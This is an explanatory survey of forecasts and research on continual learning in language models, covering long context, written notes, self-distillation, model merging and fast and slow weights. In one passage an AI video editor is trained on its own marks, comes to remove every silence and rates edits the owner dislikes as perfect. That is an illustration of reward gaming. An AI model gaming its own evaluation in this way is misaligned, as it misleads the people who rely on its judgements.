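Khoja and Hiscott (2025) replied directly to Karpathy's interview the same month in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. They sort the remaining problems by the size of the advance each needs. They think ordinary research and engineering can probably fix most of them, including weaknesses in vision. Continual learning, in their view, needs a "standard breakthrough" comparable to the one that produced OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, but probably not a new paradigm on the scale of pretrained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They also call it the most uncertain of the gaps.

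Adam Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with an "AGI Score" above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His co-author gives no probabilities. The score compares a model with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero on long-term memory storage, the score's name for continual learning.

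Those figures imply a forecast for continual learning. Each ability is worth ten points, so a model with no continual learning could score at most 90%. To score above 95%, a model would need more than half of the points for memory storage, even if it were perfect at everything else. Khoja must therefore think it at least 50% likely that a public model will reach that level by the end of 2028, and at least 80% likely by the end of 2030. His probabilities for memory alone should be higher, because a score above 95% also requires doing well on the other nine abilities. In a later note to his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast.

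A score of 50% on memory storage would still fall far short of Patel's video editor. Khoja and Hiscott's case for expecting the breakthrough soon is also rather weak. They point out that the leading companies are now working hard on the problem, and they quote Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. Their forecast is partly based on the developers' optimism, so it is not fully independent evidence.

The example of reasoning models can also support a longer forecast, and Patel used it that way in June 2025 when writing about computer use. He observed that training a model on maths and coding problems with checkable answers looks simple in retrospect, yet it took two years to get from GPT-4 to OpenAI's first reasoning model. A delay of that length fits Khoja's dates comfortably if researchers already have the right idea for continual learning. If they still need to find it, calling it a standard breakthrough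 doesn't help predict when someone will.

### Cautions from academic research

Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, doubts that researchers have the right idea yet. In January 2026 he told Transformer that Google's Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He said current methods still depend on people to feed the model neatly packaged data, and on careful arrangements to decide which parts of the model to update and when.

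To meet Liu's demanding standard for human-level learning, a system would have to collect its own training data from experience, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting the old. A human video editor does all of this without much thought and without being given labelled examples. When she notices that viewers stopped watching at a certain joke, she has to decide whether the joke or its timing was at fault, which a model with perfect memory could still be unable to do.

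Google's results do not settle this question. HOPE, the model built with Nested Learning, retained memories better than standard models, but Google's researchers did not test whether it could acquire new skills in real-world settings. HOPE was also small, with at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro.

Shibhansh Dohare, who studies continual and reinforcement learning, told Transformer that people who post about AI online are usually thinking of language models, while many academics are thinking of all AI systems, including robots. A robot can encounter a far wider range of situations than a program that handles only text. An academic who calls continual learning unsolved may therefore have a harder problem in mind than an employer who wants an assistant to learn the office routine.

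Neither researcher gave a date. Their objections count heavily against a claim that the problem is already solved, but less against a forecast for 2032, which leaves years for further research.

### A small survey of safety researchers

A series of essays on continual learning surveyed AI safety researchers in 2026. Ten replied, one of whom did not want any answers published. The others included doctoral students and staff at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

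In the survey, seven people estimated how likely it was that agents meeting an earlier wording of the three-part definition of continual learning would be widespread within three years, or by about 2029. Five gave less than 50%, and three of those gave less than 30%, so the median was between 30% and 50%.

One respondent gave 40% but would have said about 65% if the question had been about working prototypes that were not widely used because of cost, unreliability or security concerns. Another expected a wait of 10 to 15 years. A third respondent thought the definition was too loose to support a prediction.

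The survey also asked whether the first transformative AI would learn continually. It defined transformative AI as AI able to do, on its own, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs in the world or earn more than half of all wages. Four of six respondents thought continual learning was more likely than not, and three put the probability above 70%. These answers are not tied to a date, so a researcher who expects transformative AI after 2029 could think continual learning unlikely by 2029 and still expect the first transformative AI to have it.

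Seven people can't represent a field, and the people who ran the survey described it as fairly low-effort. If one respondent had answered 55% instead of 45%, only four of the seven would have been below even odds, rather than five. The respondents were also safety researchers, not specialists in building systems that learn. The spread of answers is more informative than the majority view. Answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points, even though all the respondents had read the same definition.

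### What do prediction markets show?

Metaculus, a site that collects and combines forecasts, does not appear to have a question on this ability. Manifold has several, but few people trade on them. On 14 December 2025, traders put Knoche's question about weight-based learning at 36%. By 9 May 2026 the probability had risen to 57%, despite the stricter conditions.

The rise might mean that traders had seen encouraging research, but the question had only three traders in December and twelve in May. In a market that small, one confident trader can move the price a long way. A similar question on Manifold, about a major conceptual breakthrough before 2027, stood at 40% in October 2025, also with twelve traders. A paper that merely claims very good results would not be enough to resolve that question as "yes".

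Knoche's question might be hard to settle if AI in 2027 works as Patel pictures it. Patel describes a session that lasts a week, followed by an update that the user triggers with a thumbs up. Traders could reasonably disagree about whether such an update is automatic.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well and as quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
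| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an intern, including continual learning | About a decade |
| Khoja | October 2025 | Public model with an AGI Score above 95% | 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 |
| Manifold traders | October 2025 | Major conceptual breakthrough in continual learning before 2027 | 40% |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps another five to ten years |
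| Manifold traders | December 2025 and May 2026 | Top-ten model that updates its weights from use before 2028 | 36%, then 57% |
| Patel | 2026 | AI stores lessons from each approved week in its weights | Possible by end of 2027, no probability |
| Seven safety researchers | 2026 | Widespread continual-learning agents within three years | Below 50% for five, below 30% for three |

Some of these differences are only about words. The survey respondent who would have gone from 40% to 65% shows roughly how much wording can matter, since his beliefs about the technology didn't change. People also define "agent" differently. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he saw Karpathy's claim that they would take a decade. He then noticed that Karpathy was using a different definition. Khoja and Hiscott likewise concede that their idea of AGI may not be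 exactly the same as Karpathy's.

Patel's and Karpathy's forecasts are probably closer than their headlines suggest. An AI that could learn any office job as a person does would also make a good intern. The three-year gap between the forecasts is small, given that one is a very wide distribution and the other is a date chosen by intuition.

Forecasters would disagree on other points even if they shared a definition. Kokotajlo accepts Patel's description of the event but gives even odds that it will happen by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. Khoja thinks one breakthrough comparable to past ones may be enough, while Liu describes several unsolved problems, including forgetting. Forecasters also disagree about how much a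 system can learn from the few corrections that one employer provides. A model that learned different jobs for different users, from about a hundred corrections each, would be strong evidence for the earlier dates, but a model that only forgets a little less than its predecessors would not.

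## Could longer context and written notes be enough?

An AI that could hold six months of work in its context window, or keep good enough notes on it, might learn a job without any change to its weights. Forecasters who believe this can expect continual learning without a new learning method, as long as context windows keep growing and models keep getting better at using them. Amodei named longer context as one way Anthropic might solve continual learning by early 2028. Patel doubts that this would be enough for most jobs.

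### The case for context

Amodei's main evidence comes from programming. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, but Amodei told Patel that a model gets the same understanding by reading the code into its context window. He said that users of Claude Code have bigger complaints than its lack of a year's experience at their company. He described in-context learning as a slightly weaker and shorter-term version of how people learn on the job, and pointed out that he would need days or weeks to read a million words.

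In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, an August 2025 reply to Patel, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects to using people as the standard. He compares AI developers to aircraft designers who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737. He argues that language models will not learn continually as people do, but that with more context and computing power, the systems built around them will appear to. He expected these systems' grasp of subtle context to start seeming magical within about 18 months, or by February 2027.

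Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reported in February 2026 that when he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a complex project, it looked through his earlier projects for similar problems. Typically, it noted that an unrelated project two months earlier had run into trouble because a dataset needed an extra preparation step, and said it would allow for this in its new plan. Ball thought a software engineer might learn such a lesson over weeks or months of work, and he concluded that no breakthrough was needed. However, Claude could find the lesson only because files from the old project were still on his computer, and it would have run into the problem again if nobody had recorded it.

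The researcher Daniel Paleka summarizes the method as giving the model a long context window and a file in which to store all useful feedback. When a section of that file grows long, the model turns it into a separate skill file.

Samuel Hammond, an economist, and Zvi Mowshowitz add that frequent new base models reduce the value of updating old ones. Suppose a firm spends two months training its own copy of a model, and its supplier releases a better model two months later. The firm must repeat the training or stay one model behind, but it can give its written notes to the new model the same day. In February 2026 Mowshowitz predicted that skills and context would be "plenty good enough", and that this would be clear within the year.

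This argument is stronger for general ability than for knowledge of a particular workplace. A new model may be better at law than the old one, but it has no more information about the firm's clients. A firm could also train the new model on its saved records, which would mean paying for the training again but keeping the experience. Hammond himself says only that in-context learning is "(almost) all you need". He expects developers to add a step that turns the contents of the context window into a small change to the weights, so that the next session can start with an empty window.

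### What notes leave out

Patel replied to Amodei that programming is unusual because the codebase acts as a memory. A programmer's changes go into the text that the next programmer reads. Patel did not know how many other jobs have this advantage, and thought it explained why AI had progressed so fast at coding. Amodei thought the point supported his own view, since it implies that a model can get everything it needs from context when such a record exists. They may both be right, because the example doesn't show how many jobs produce one. Mowshowitz thinks other workplaces could simply start writing more down.

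It seems reasonable that longer context and written notes could be enough for facts and procedures. Patel's comparison with saxophone students who pass notes to one another, however, is about skills. In 2026 he put it more strongly on the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that even an endless line of beginners could not write a text that would let the next student play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to build up in one brain.

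Patel's argument is convincing about written notes but weaker against a long context window. A model that can reread everything it has tried is more like one student who remembers all her practice, and Patel agrees that models learn quickly within a session. A newly released model also already has skills. It may be closer to a professional saxophonist who joins a band, reads a note that the leader likes slow endings, and plays them that evening. How strong Patel's argument is therefore depends on how much of a job is new skill and how much is information that an already skilled worker can use immediately.

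### How much memory would six months take?

Patel's objection to very long context windows is that the memory they need keeps growing. As a model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each token and consults them when it processes later tokens. Engineers call this working memory the KV cache. A footnote to Patel's 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model with 70 billion weights. Its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes (KB) with every token, so a million tokens need:

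320 KB × 1,000,000 = 320 gigabytes (GB)

The weights take up only 140 GB, at 16 bits each. Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens, so for each training token the finished model has room for:

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits

At that rate, a million tokens of training leave about 9 KB in the weights. The model uses roughly 35 million times as much storage per token for text in its context as for text from its training. When Patel asked Amodei about fitting six months of learning into context, he mentioned windows of 10 million and 100 million tokens. On Llama 3's figures, these would need 3.2 and 32 terabytes (TB) of working memory for each AI worker.

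These figures measure storage, not how much the model learned. The working memory is large partly because it keeps every token ready for immediate use, including those not worth remembering. The text of a million tokens takes up only a few megabytes, so a company could keep it on an ordinary disk and have the model reread the relevant parts. This would use less memory but more computation. Researchers can also compress the working memory or have the model consult only part of it, and Patel accepts that these methods already work.

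He also argues that compression helps people learn. People keep a few intuitions and the big picture from their experience, and he says those who can recall random tables of numbers years later often struggle with abstractions. This is weak evidence about AI, since a model might be able to keep the full record and still draw general lessons from it.

Amodei calls longer context an engineering problem. Patel had objected that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed near that size since. That overlooks Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts two million tokens. He also said users had told him that models get worse when the window is very full. Amodei replied that this can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. The developer would have to train on longer contexts and find enough memory to serve them.

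Training on longer contexts has its own drawback, as Patel suggested, because the same amount of text yields fewer examples. Fifteen trillion tokens make about 117 million training examples of 128,000 tokens each, but only 150,000 examples of 100 million tokens. To teach a model to use six months of experience, many of those examples would have to be connected records of months of work, which are much harder to find than web pages. Patel also thinks Amodei's explanation hints that skills learned on short tasks do not fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

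### Payroll software and video editing

A programmer who takes over a company's payroll software can read the code to see how it calculates pay, the tests to see what results it should give, and a log of past changes to see who changed what, and often why. At ten tokens a line, 100,000 lines of code come to a million tokens, which a model can read far faster than a new employee. The model will still miss things that nobody wrote down, such as why the finance department distrusts one of the reports, but it can ask and store the answer in a note. Context and notes could plausibly replace most of what a person learns in this job.

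Some of what Patel's video editor learns fits in a note, such as the owner's dislike of music under speech. Her sense of how long to hold a silence after a joke doesn't fit in a note, because the right length depends on the joke. A long context window would help more here, because the model could compare its own cuts with the owner's 130 corrections and try to work out what he likes.

But video takes up a lot of context, about a million tokens per hour by Patel's estimate. At one hour of footage per working day, six months would come to 130 million tokens, which would need about 42 TB of working memory at Llama 3's memory use per token. Transcripts are much smaller, but they leave out the faces and most of the timing that a video editor has to judge.

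Models also fall short at picking clips from a transcript, so the size of video files does not explain all of Patel's difficulties. Mowshowitz replies that if models already do a seven-out-of-ten job, they should reach nine reasonably soon, especially with help. He would bet that Claude Opus 4.6 could learn most of an editor's tasks in six months if it got as much attention as a new editor. It would need copious notes and, for now, constant supervision. Patel has tried something similar on a smaller scale. By June 2025, he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his show, which he rated five out of ten (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Those tools used much older models, so his results do not settle Mowshowitz's bet.

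### Experiments from 2026

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on work that resembles the payroll job. They gave it 109 tasks in four settings, including fixing faults in one software library and repairing queries for one database. The tasks in each setting shared a structure that the model could discover as it worked. The researchers scored each task before the model could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

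Without memory, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. With its past attempts and their results in the context window, it succeeded 49.4% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning, which changed a small set of extra weights, raised the success rate to 51.6%. Context alone accounted for 20.6 percentage points of the total 22.8-point gain.

When the model remembered earlier tasks, it looked up less information and finished sooner, but it also often failed to inspect the new task or check its answer. Reinforcement learning helped restore those habits. The experiment supports relying on context for jobs made up of closely related tasks, although its conditions were easier than those in most workplaces. The model made 16 attempts at a task in each round and received an automatic verdict on every one, and no sequence was longer than 44 tasks.

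Written instructions did worse when the work changed from one subject to another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on another small model, Qwen3-8B, which learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, raised accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE, which edits a playbook of lessons, showed a similar rise and fall. Only a form of self-distillation, which changes the weights, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

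Forgetting can therefore affect notes as well as weights. Some of the loss may come from carrying one set of instructions from subject to subject, and separate skill files like Paleka's might reduce it. The playbook also did better in a different test, where it helped agents with long chains of actions that kept changing their environment, though their success rate still fell as the chains grew longer.

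Keeping everything also carries risks. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) cites research in which agents performed worse when their stored memory grew without limit, because old errors spread into later work. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) predicts that ever longer context will reach a bottleneck on long tasks, and *Position* (2026) argues for combining in-context learning with changes to the weights. However, the two experiments used small models, and larger ones may handle long records better. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, newer models are getting better at finding information in crowded context windows.

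### Unlimited context and the first day on the job

Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI forecasts, thought that context windows of almost any length, with little loss of quality, could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected more difficulty with what he calls the "first day on the job" problem, where an AI has to learn an obscure job from its first day. He thinks the AI would need reinforcement learning aimed at the unusual things it encounters in that job.

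His reason is that in-context learning needs far fewer examples than the training that creates a model, but produces weaker skills. They are weaker still compared with those from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For example, he says a model cannot learn in context to play chess as well as the best people do. A longer context window would let it consult more games but would not make it play that well.

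Few office jobs require skill close to a grandmaster's, so an employer might not notice this limit for a long time. In 2027, a company could release a product with nearly unlimited context and call it continual learning. It could greatly help the payroll programmer without replacing Patel's human editors. Nesov thought such a product might add only modest revenue, and he expected it to have even less effect on when AGI arrives.

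## Which methods could put experience into a model's weights, and how far have they got?

Reinforcement learning already changes a model's weights in response to its own attempts, so a developer could in principle run it on the job. For example, an AI video editor could learn from the owner's verdict on each episode it cuts. This is difficult because current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, two gaps that Greenblatt named in his June 2025 reply to Patel.

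Good judgement is hard to get because it has to stay accurate while the model trains to score well on it. Suppose an AI editor gives itself high marks for cuts without silences, and the owner at first agrees with nine out of ten of its marks. After a month of training for high marks, the AI may remove every silence, including the ones that made the jokes work, and give itself perfect marks for edits the owner dislikes.

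Models learn little from each attempt partly because ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole attempt a single score. If a model edits an episode with 200 cuts and gets a bad score, the score doesn't show which cuts were at fault, and identifying them takes many more attempts. Patel argues in a 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that making that many attempts is practical only where a thousand copies of a model can try the same task from the same starting point. Developers can copy a code repository a thousand times, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout, and nobody can rerun a court case or an election. Greenblatt thought AI companies had probably made reinforcement learning more efficient, since they have strong commercial reasons to, but he conceded that there was no great public evidence of it.

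### How self-distillation works

On-policy self-distillation tries to get more out of each attempt. A model works through a session and gathers useful context, such as the owner's corrections. Then a copy of the model without that context attempts a task. ("On-policy" means that the model trains on its own attempts, not on text from elsewhere.) Another copy, which has the context, reads the attempt and calculates at each word what it would have been likely to write there. Training moves the probabilities of the copy without context towards those of the copy with it. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is:

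L = E[ Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) ]

t counts the words in the attempt, pₜ is the set of probabilities for word t without the context, and qₜ is the set with the context, given the same earlier words. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It equals the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next words, and it is zero when the two sets agree. E is the average over the attempts the model might make.

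Suppose a model is asked whether to have music under an interview, and it answers in two words. Without the context, its first word is "keep" 80% of the time and "cut" 20%. With the context, which records that the owner dislikes music under speech, those figures are reversed. The second word is "it" 90% of the time and "this" 10%, with or without the context.

Word one: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83

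Word two: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0

The loss is 0.83, and all of it comes from the choice between "keep" and "cut". Once the model chooses "cut" 80% of the time without being reminded, the loss is zero and training no longer changes the model.

Fine-tuning on a transcript instead trains the model to reproduce the transcript's exact words. If the transcript contains the answer "cut it", the loss starts at −ln 0.2 − ln 0.9 ≈ 1.71. After the model has learned the owner's preference, the loss is still −ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 ≈ 0.33, so training keeps changing the weights until the model writes exactly those two words every time. A real transcript contains thousands of incidental words like "it", and learning to reproduce them changes weights that other abilities may depend on. This is one reason to expect less forgetting from self-distillation.

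The method needs no external reward because the comparison between the two copies supplies one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that it is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the reward for each word is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the context to its probability without it. In the example, the reward is ln 4 (about 1.39) for "cut", −1.39 for "keep" and zero for "it". *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the same ratio to learn from complaints. If a user replies "I said YES or NO only" to a long answer, the model recomputes the probability of each word in that answer with the complaint in its context, and training discourages the words that have become less likely.

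Self-distillation doesn't need anyone to score the model's attempts, but the context still has to contain the right lesson. If a polite owner calls a poor edit fine, the copy of the model with that context will teach the other copy to repeat the edit. Self-distillation therefore does more to increase how much a model learns from each attempt than to solve the problem of judging whether the attempt was good.

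### What it has achieved

Shenfeld and colleagues ran most of their tests on a model with 7 billion weights. It learned in turn to answer chemistry questions, choose software tools and reason about medical cases, and kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, earlier skills declined as soon as training moved on. They also trained the model on about 200,000 tokens of articles about natural disasters in 2025. It then answered 89% of questions about them without any error, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91% for a model that could look up the right article.

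On the chemistry questions, the method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning grew with model size. It did worse with a model of 3 billion weights, four percentage points better with 7 billion, and seven points better with 14 billion, the largest size tested. A plausible reason is that larger models make better use of context and so produce better teaching. The trend is encouraging for far larger commercial models, but it comes from one task and one family of models. The method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

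Each of these lessons came with an expert's example, which most workplaces don't provide. On the tool-choosing task, the model was right 42% of the time without the example and 100% with it. Shenfeld and colleagues left the problem of learning from imperfect examples and ordinary conversations to future work.

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained models without an expert. Models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights played two text games without being told the rules. Each model wrote down lessons from a few dozen games, self-distillation moved those lessons into its weights, and it played again. The models won more often with each round. By the third round, one model's answers were about 70% of their original length. An earlier paper in the same series, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), also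 applied the idea to maths problems, without an answer key.

This loop is close to what Patel hopes for by the end of 2027, but the games were an easier test than a real job. Each training round used 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games, whereas the owner of a video channel might make 130 corrections in six months. The games also gave immediate feedback when the player fell into a hole.

### Where self-distillation fails

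A model that learns only from its own attempts needs some of them to be nearly right. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) examined cases where the model failed every time without context. On-policy distillation, which trains on the model's own attempts, helped only marginally in these cases. Off-policy distillation, which doesn't rely on those attempts, still taught the model a substantial amount from the same context. New employees often need the most help with tasks like these.

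Self-distillation can also damage careful reasoning. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) used it to train five models that reason at length before they answer. The copy acting as teacher could see full solutions to maths problems. After training, all five models scored lower on competition maths, and the smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. There is little need to write "wait" and check a step when the solution is visible, so learning from the teacher discouraged the copy being trained from checking too, although it had no solution to rely on.

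The harm was milder when the context held only the final answer. Shenfeld and colleagues' data gave answers without the reasoning, which may help to explain why they saw a reasoning model improve from 31.2% to 43.7% on medical questions. A complete record of a solved project might do more harm than a note that the owner dislikes music under speech, which would probably do little.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, raise a more serious doubt about whether self-distillation can work over a series of updates. They used a form of it called SDPO to train a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. The model specialised quickly, scoring 56.4% on maths after the maths stage, compared with 44.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. After the other three stages, its maths score was 34.4%, barely above the 32.7% it had started with, and its tool-use score had fallen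 from 48.9% to 9.9%. Another version, in which the copy of the model used as the teacher changed quickly along with the learner, collapsed after the third stage. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning improved less at first but finished above the original model in every category.

Patel argued that self-distillation changes a model only as much as a task requires, but Wang and colleagues found that it changed their model's weights more than reinforcement learning did. They used a different method from Shenfeld and colleagues, who gave the teaching copy of their model an expert's example for each task, so both sets of results can be right. The good result over three skills still doesn't show that self-distillation would work for any three skills, let alone for six months of weekly updates.

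### Rehearsal and merging

Rehearsing old material can prevent much of the forgetting. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion weights logic, maths, code, safety and instruction following in sequence. Without rehearsal, the model finished 6.2 points below one that had learned all five together. Qiu then mixed old questions into each new stage and used the previous version of the model as the teacher for them. This recovered 5.8 of the 6.2 points without storing any older version.

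The number of rehearsal steps grows quickly if every update counts as a new subject. Qiu allowed seven training steps per earlier subject at each stage, so five stages needed 7 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 70 steps. At the same rate, 26 weekly updates would need 2,275 steps and 365 nightly ones about 465,000. These figures are pessimistic because a real job would not produce a new subject every night, but a system learning on the job would have to group related lessons itself.

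Developers already use related techniques on much larger models before release. Qiu reports that the training of GLM-5, a large Chinese model, runs in stages and ends with distillation from a copy saved after each stage. Qiu also describes engineers fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on a company's internal documents. Its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79, and distillation from the earlier version raised it to 83. These cases are encouraging signs that the techniques can work at scale, but engineers chose the data and decided when each stage began and ended.

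Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, question whether a model needs to learn from its own attempts at all. Their method, grafting, fine-tunes an early version of a model, saved before its final stages of training, and adds a scaled-down copy of the change to the finished model:

new weights = finished weights + λ × (early weights after training − early weights before)

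If training moves a weight in the early version from 1.6 to 2.2, the change is 0.6. If the same weight in the finished model is 2.0 and λ is 0.5, its new value is 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.3.

The early version helps because the final stages of training make a model more likely to treat a new task as one it already knows. In the researchers' simplified model, if a share ε of the new task goes to the part of the network that handles an old task, that part receives ε/(1 − ε) times as much correction as the part that should be learning. This ratio is 1/4 when ε is 20% and 1/19 when ε is 5%.

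Wu and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion weights on maths problems that the models nearly always failed. Grafting did better than self-distillation on both the new problems and older tests. It roughly doubled success on the new problems when the models trained on their own reasoning. When the solutions came from a stronger model, the experiments used about 1,000 to 1,500 examples, still far more than one employer could supply. Repeated merging also has risks. When Qiu used another merging method to add five specialised models one at a time, the resulting model responded safely to only 19.6% of a set of harmful requests.

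### A year of nightly lessons

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports the longest test. In 127 simulated working lives, some lasting a year, a small model attempted 30 tasks a day, mostly shopping for a simulated customer. Each night, a judge chose which attempts were worth learning from, and training stored them in a small set of extra LoRA weights. Kongsilp varied the judge between lives and kept the rest of the routine much the same.

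When the model judged itself, it improved and then got worse. Kongsilp also tried a separate model that read only the customer's reactions. One version counted polite thanks as success, and performance collapsed in three of its five runs after a first night of bad lessons. An improved version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For only two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of a judge that knew the true outcome. Its lessons remained accurate but were too few, and by day 60 it did no better than the self-judging model.

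Both of Greenblatt's gaps appear in this experiment. Shopping lives tended to end worse when a larger share of their lessons were failed attempts (a correlation of −0.81 across 97 of the lives), so bad judgement did a lot of harm. But good judgement was not enough when there was little to learn from.

Kongsilp's models had at most 1.7 billion weights, and larger ones would probably judge better. But size would not fix the problem in a set of customer-service tasks where customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which a customer had thanked the agent. The owner of a video channel can at least watch the edit, but someone who asks an AI to draft a contract may not learn for years that a clause was bad.

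### Fast and slow weights

Google researchers have tried to reduce forgetting by changing the network itself. In Titans, a design from December 2024, a small memory module updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning extends this by updating different weights at different speeds. Some change immediately, while others change rarely, which protects what they store.

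Suppose an AI editor's fast weights changed after every correction and its slow weights after every 50. Over six months and 130 corrections, the fast weights would change 130 times and the slow ones twice. A request for sleigh bells in one Christmas episode could fade from the fast weights without affecting the slow ones, while a preference that came up every week would have time to reach them.

HOPE, the model built this way, also includes a component that learns how to update itself. *Nested Learning* (2025) reports promising results in adding knowledge, learning from a few examples and reasoning over long contexts. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-updating component to images and reports that it became unstable without a limit on the size of its updates.

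According to Transformer, the roboticist Chris Paxton thought that HOPE, which had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, seemed far from useful for anything beyond toy tasks. Bing Liu also objected that the idea was not new, and that a model with several parts learning at once gets "really hard to control", because nobody can tell which part caused a mistake. This could matter to an employer as much as forgetting, since a company whose AI quotes the wrong prices needs to know what to undo.

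Google's "sleep" method of October 2026 seems to combine fast and slow learning with self-distillation. Qiu describes a method of that name in which the pre-update model teaches small added sets of weights.

### Training notes, memory slots and test-time training

SEAL, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in June 2025, lets a model write its own training notes. After reading an article, for example, the model might list facts that follow from it. The system fine-tunes the model on the notes and quizzes it. Reinforcement learning then rewards notes that led to a good score, so the model gradually learns to write notes that are useful to train on.

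SEAL became known for raising a model's score on a set of visual puzzles from 0% to 72.5%. The result is accurate but makes the method look better than it is. The model that scored 0% only saw examples in its context window, and one that wrote notes without having practised already scored 20%. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because they could be solved with the right training, and a training scheme designed by people solved all eight. A model with 7 billion weights also forgot earlier articles as it learned new ones. SEAL needs a quiz with known answers while the model is learning to write notes, and few jobs provide one.

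Sparse memory fine-tuning, which researchers at Meta described in October 2025, deals with forgetting more directly. It uses a model with a very large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for each word. To add new facts, the training program finds the slots that the new text uses much more than ordinary text does, and changes only those. In the toy model with weights p and q, this would mean changing q, which only the new task uses, and leaving p alone. After a model with about 1.3 billion weights learned new facts this way, its score on older factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA. The researchers tested facts rather than skills, so their results are weak evidence about whether an AI could learn comic timing this way.

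Test-time training changes a model's weights while it works on a problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes one version, TTRL, which rewards answers that match the majority vote among the model's own attempts. If nine of 16 attempts at a sum give 42, training makes 42 more likely, and nobody has to supply the correct answer. If 42 is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. Voting also works only when answers can match, and 16 edits of the same interview will all be different. Developers often discard the weight changes after each problem, so the model retains nothing from the training.

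### Practising in simulations

Patel's most speculative suggestion, which he calls dreaming, is that an AI could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. A user would type a command at the end of a session, and the model would use a lot of computing power to write practice tasks based on what it had seen and train on them. This could make up for low sample efficiency, because a few real corrections might support thousands of simulated attempts.

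Simulated practice has a precedent in games. EfficientZero, a program built a couple of years after DeepMind's AlphaZero, would probably beat a human novice after each had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours. For each step in the real game, it plays dozens of simulated games internally. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such practice should be counted too. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and the commenter thinks that number would still matter even if all but 100 of the games had taken place "in its head". The distinction still matters to employers, because simulated practice uses more computing power but doesn't require more patience from them.

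A model may not be able to simulate a workplace well enough to learn from it. An Atari game has simple rules that never change, but to practise editing comedy, the AI would need a simulated owner who reacts to a pause as the real one would. A model that could build that simulation would already know most of what it was trying to learn. Patel accepts that simulating the world is much harder than simulating Go. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed go further and call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator. They want models to keep learning from real experience instead, using continual backpropagation, an algorithm meant to keep a network able to learn.

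Simulated practice looks most promising for work that software can reproduce closely. An AI that maintains a payroll system could copy the whole system, invent unusual cases and test its changes overnight. This practice would help with the part of the job that models already do well.

| Method | Lasting improvement | Keeps earlier abilities | Learns from the feedback of an ordinary job |
|---|---|---|---|
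| Self-distillation | Yes, for skills, facts and simple games | Over three skills in one experiment, but not over four subjects in another | Not shown; uses expert examples or many recorded attempts |
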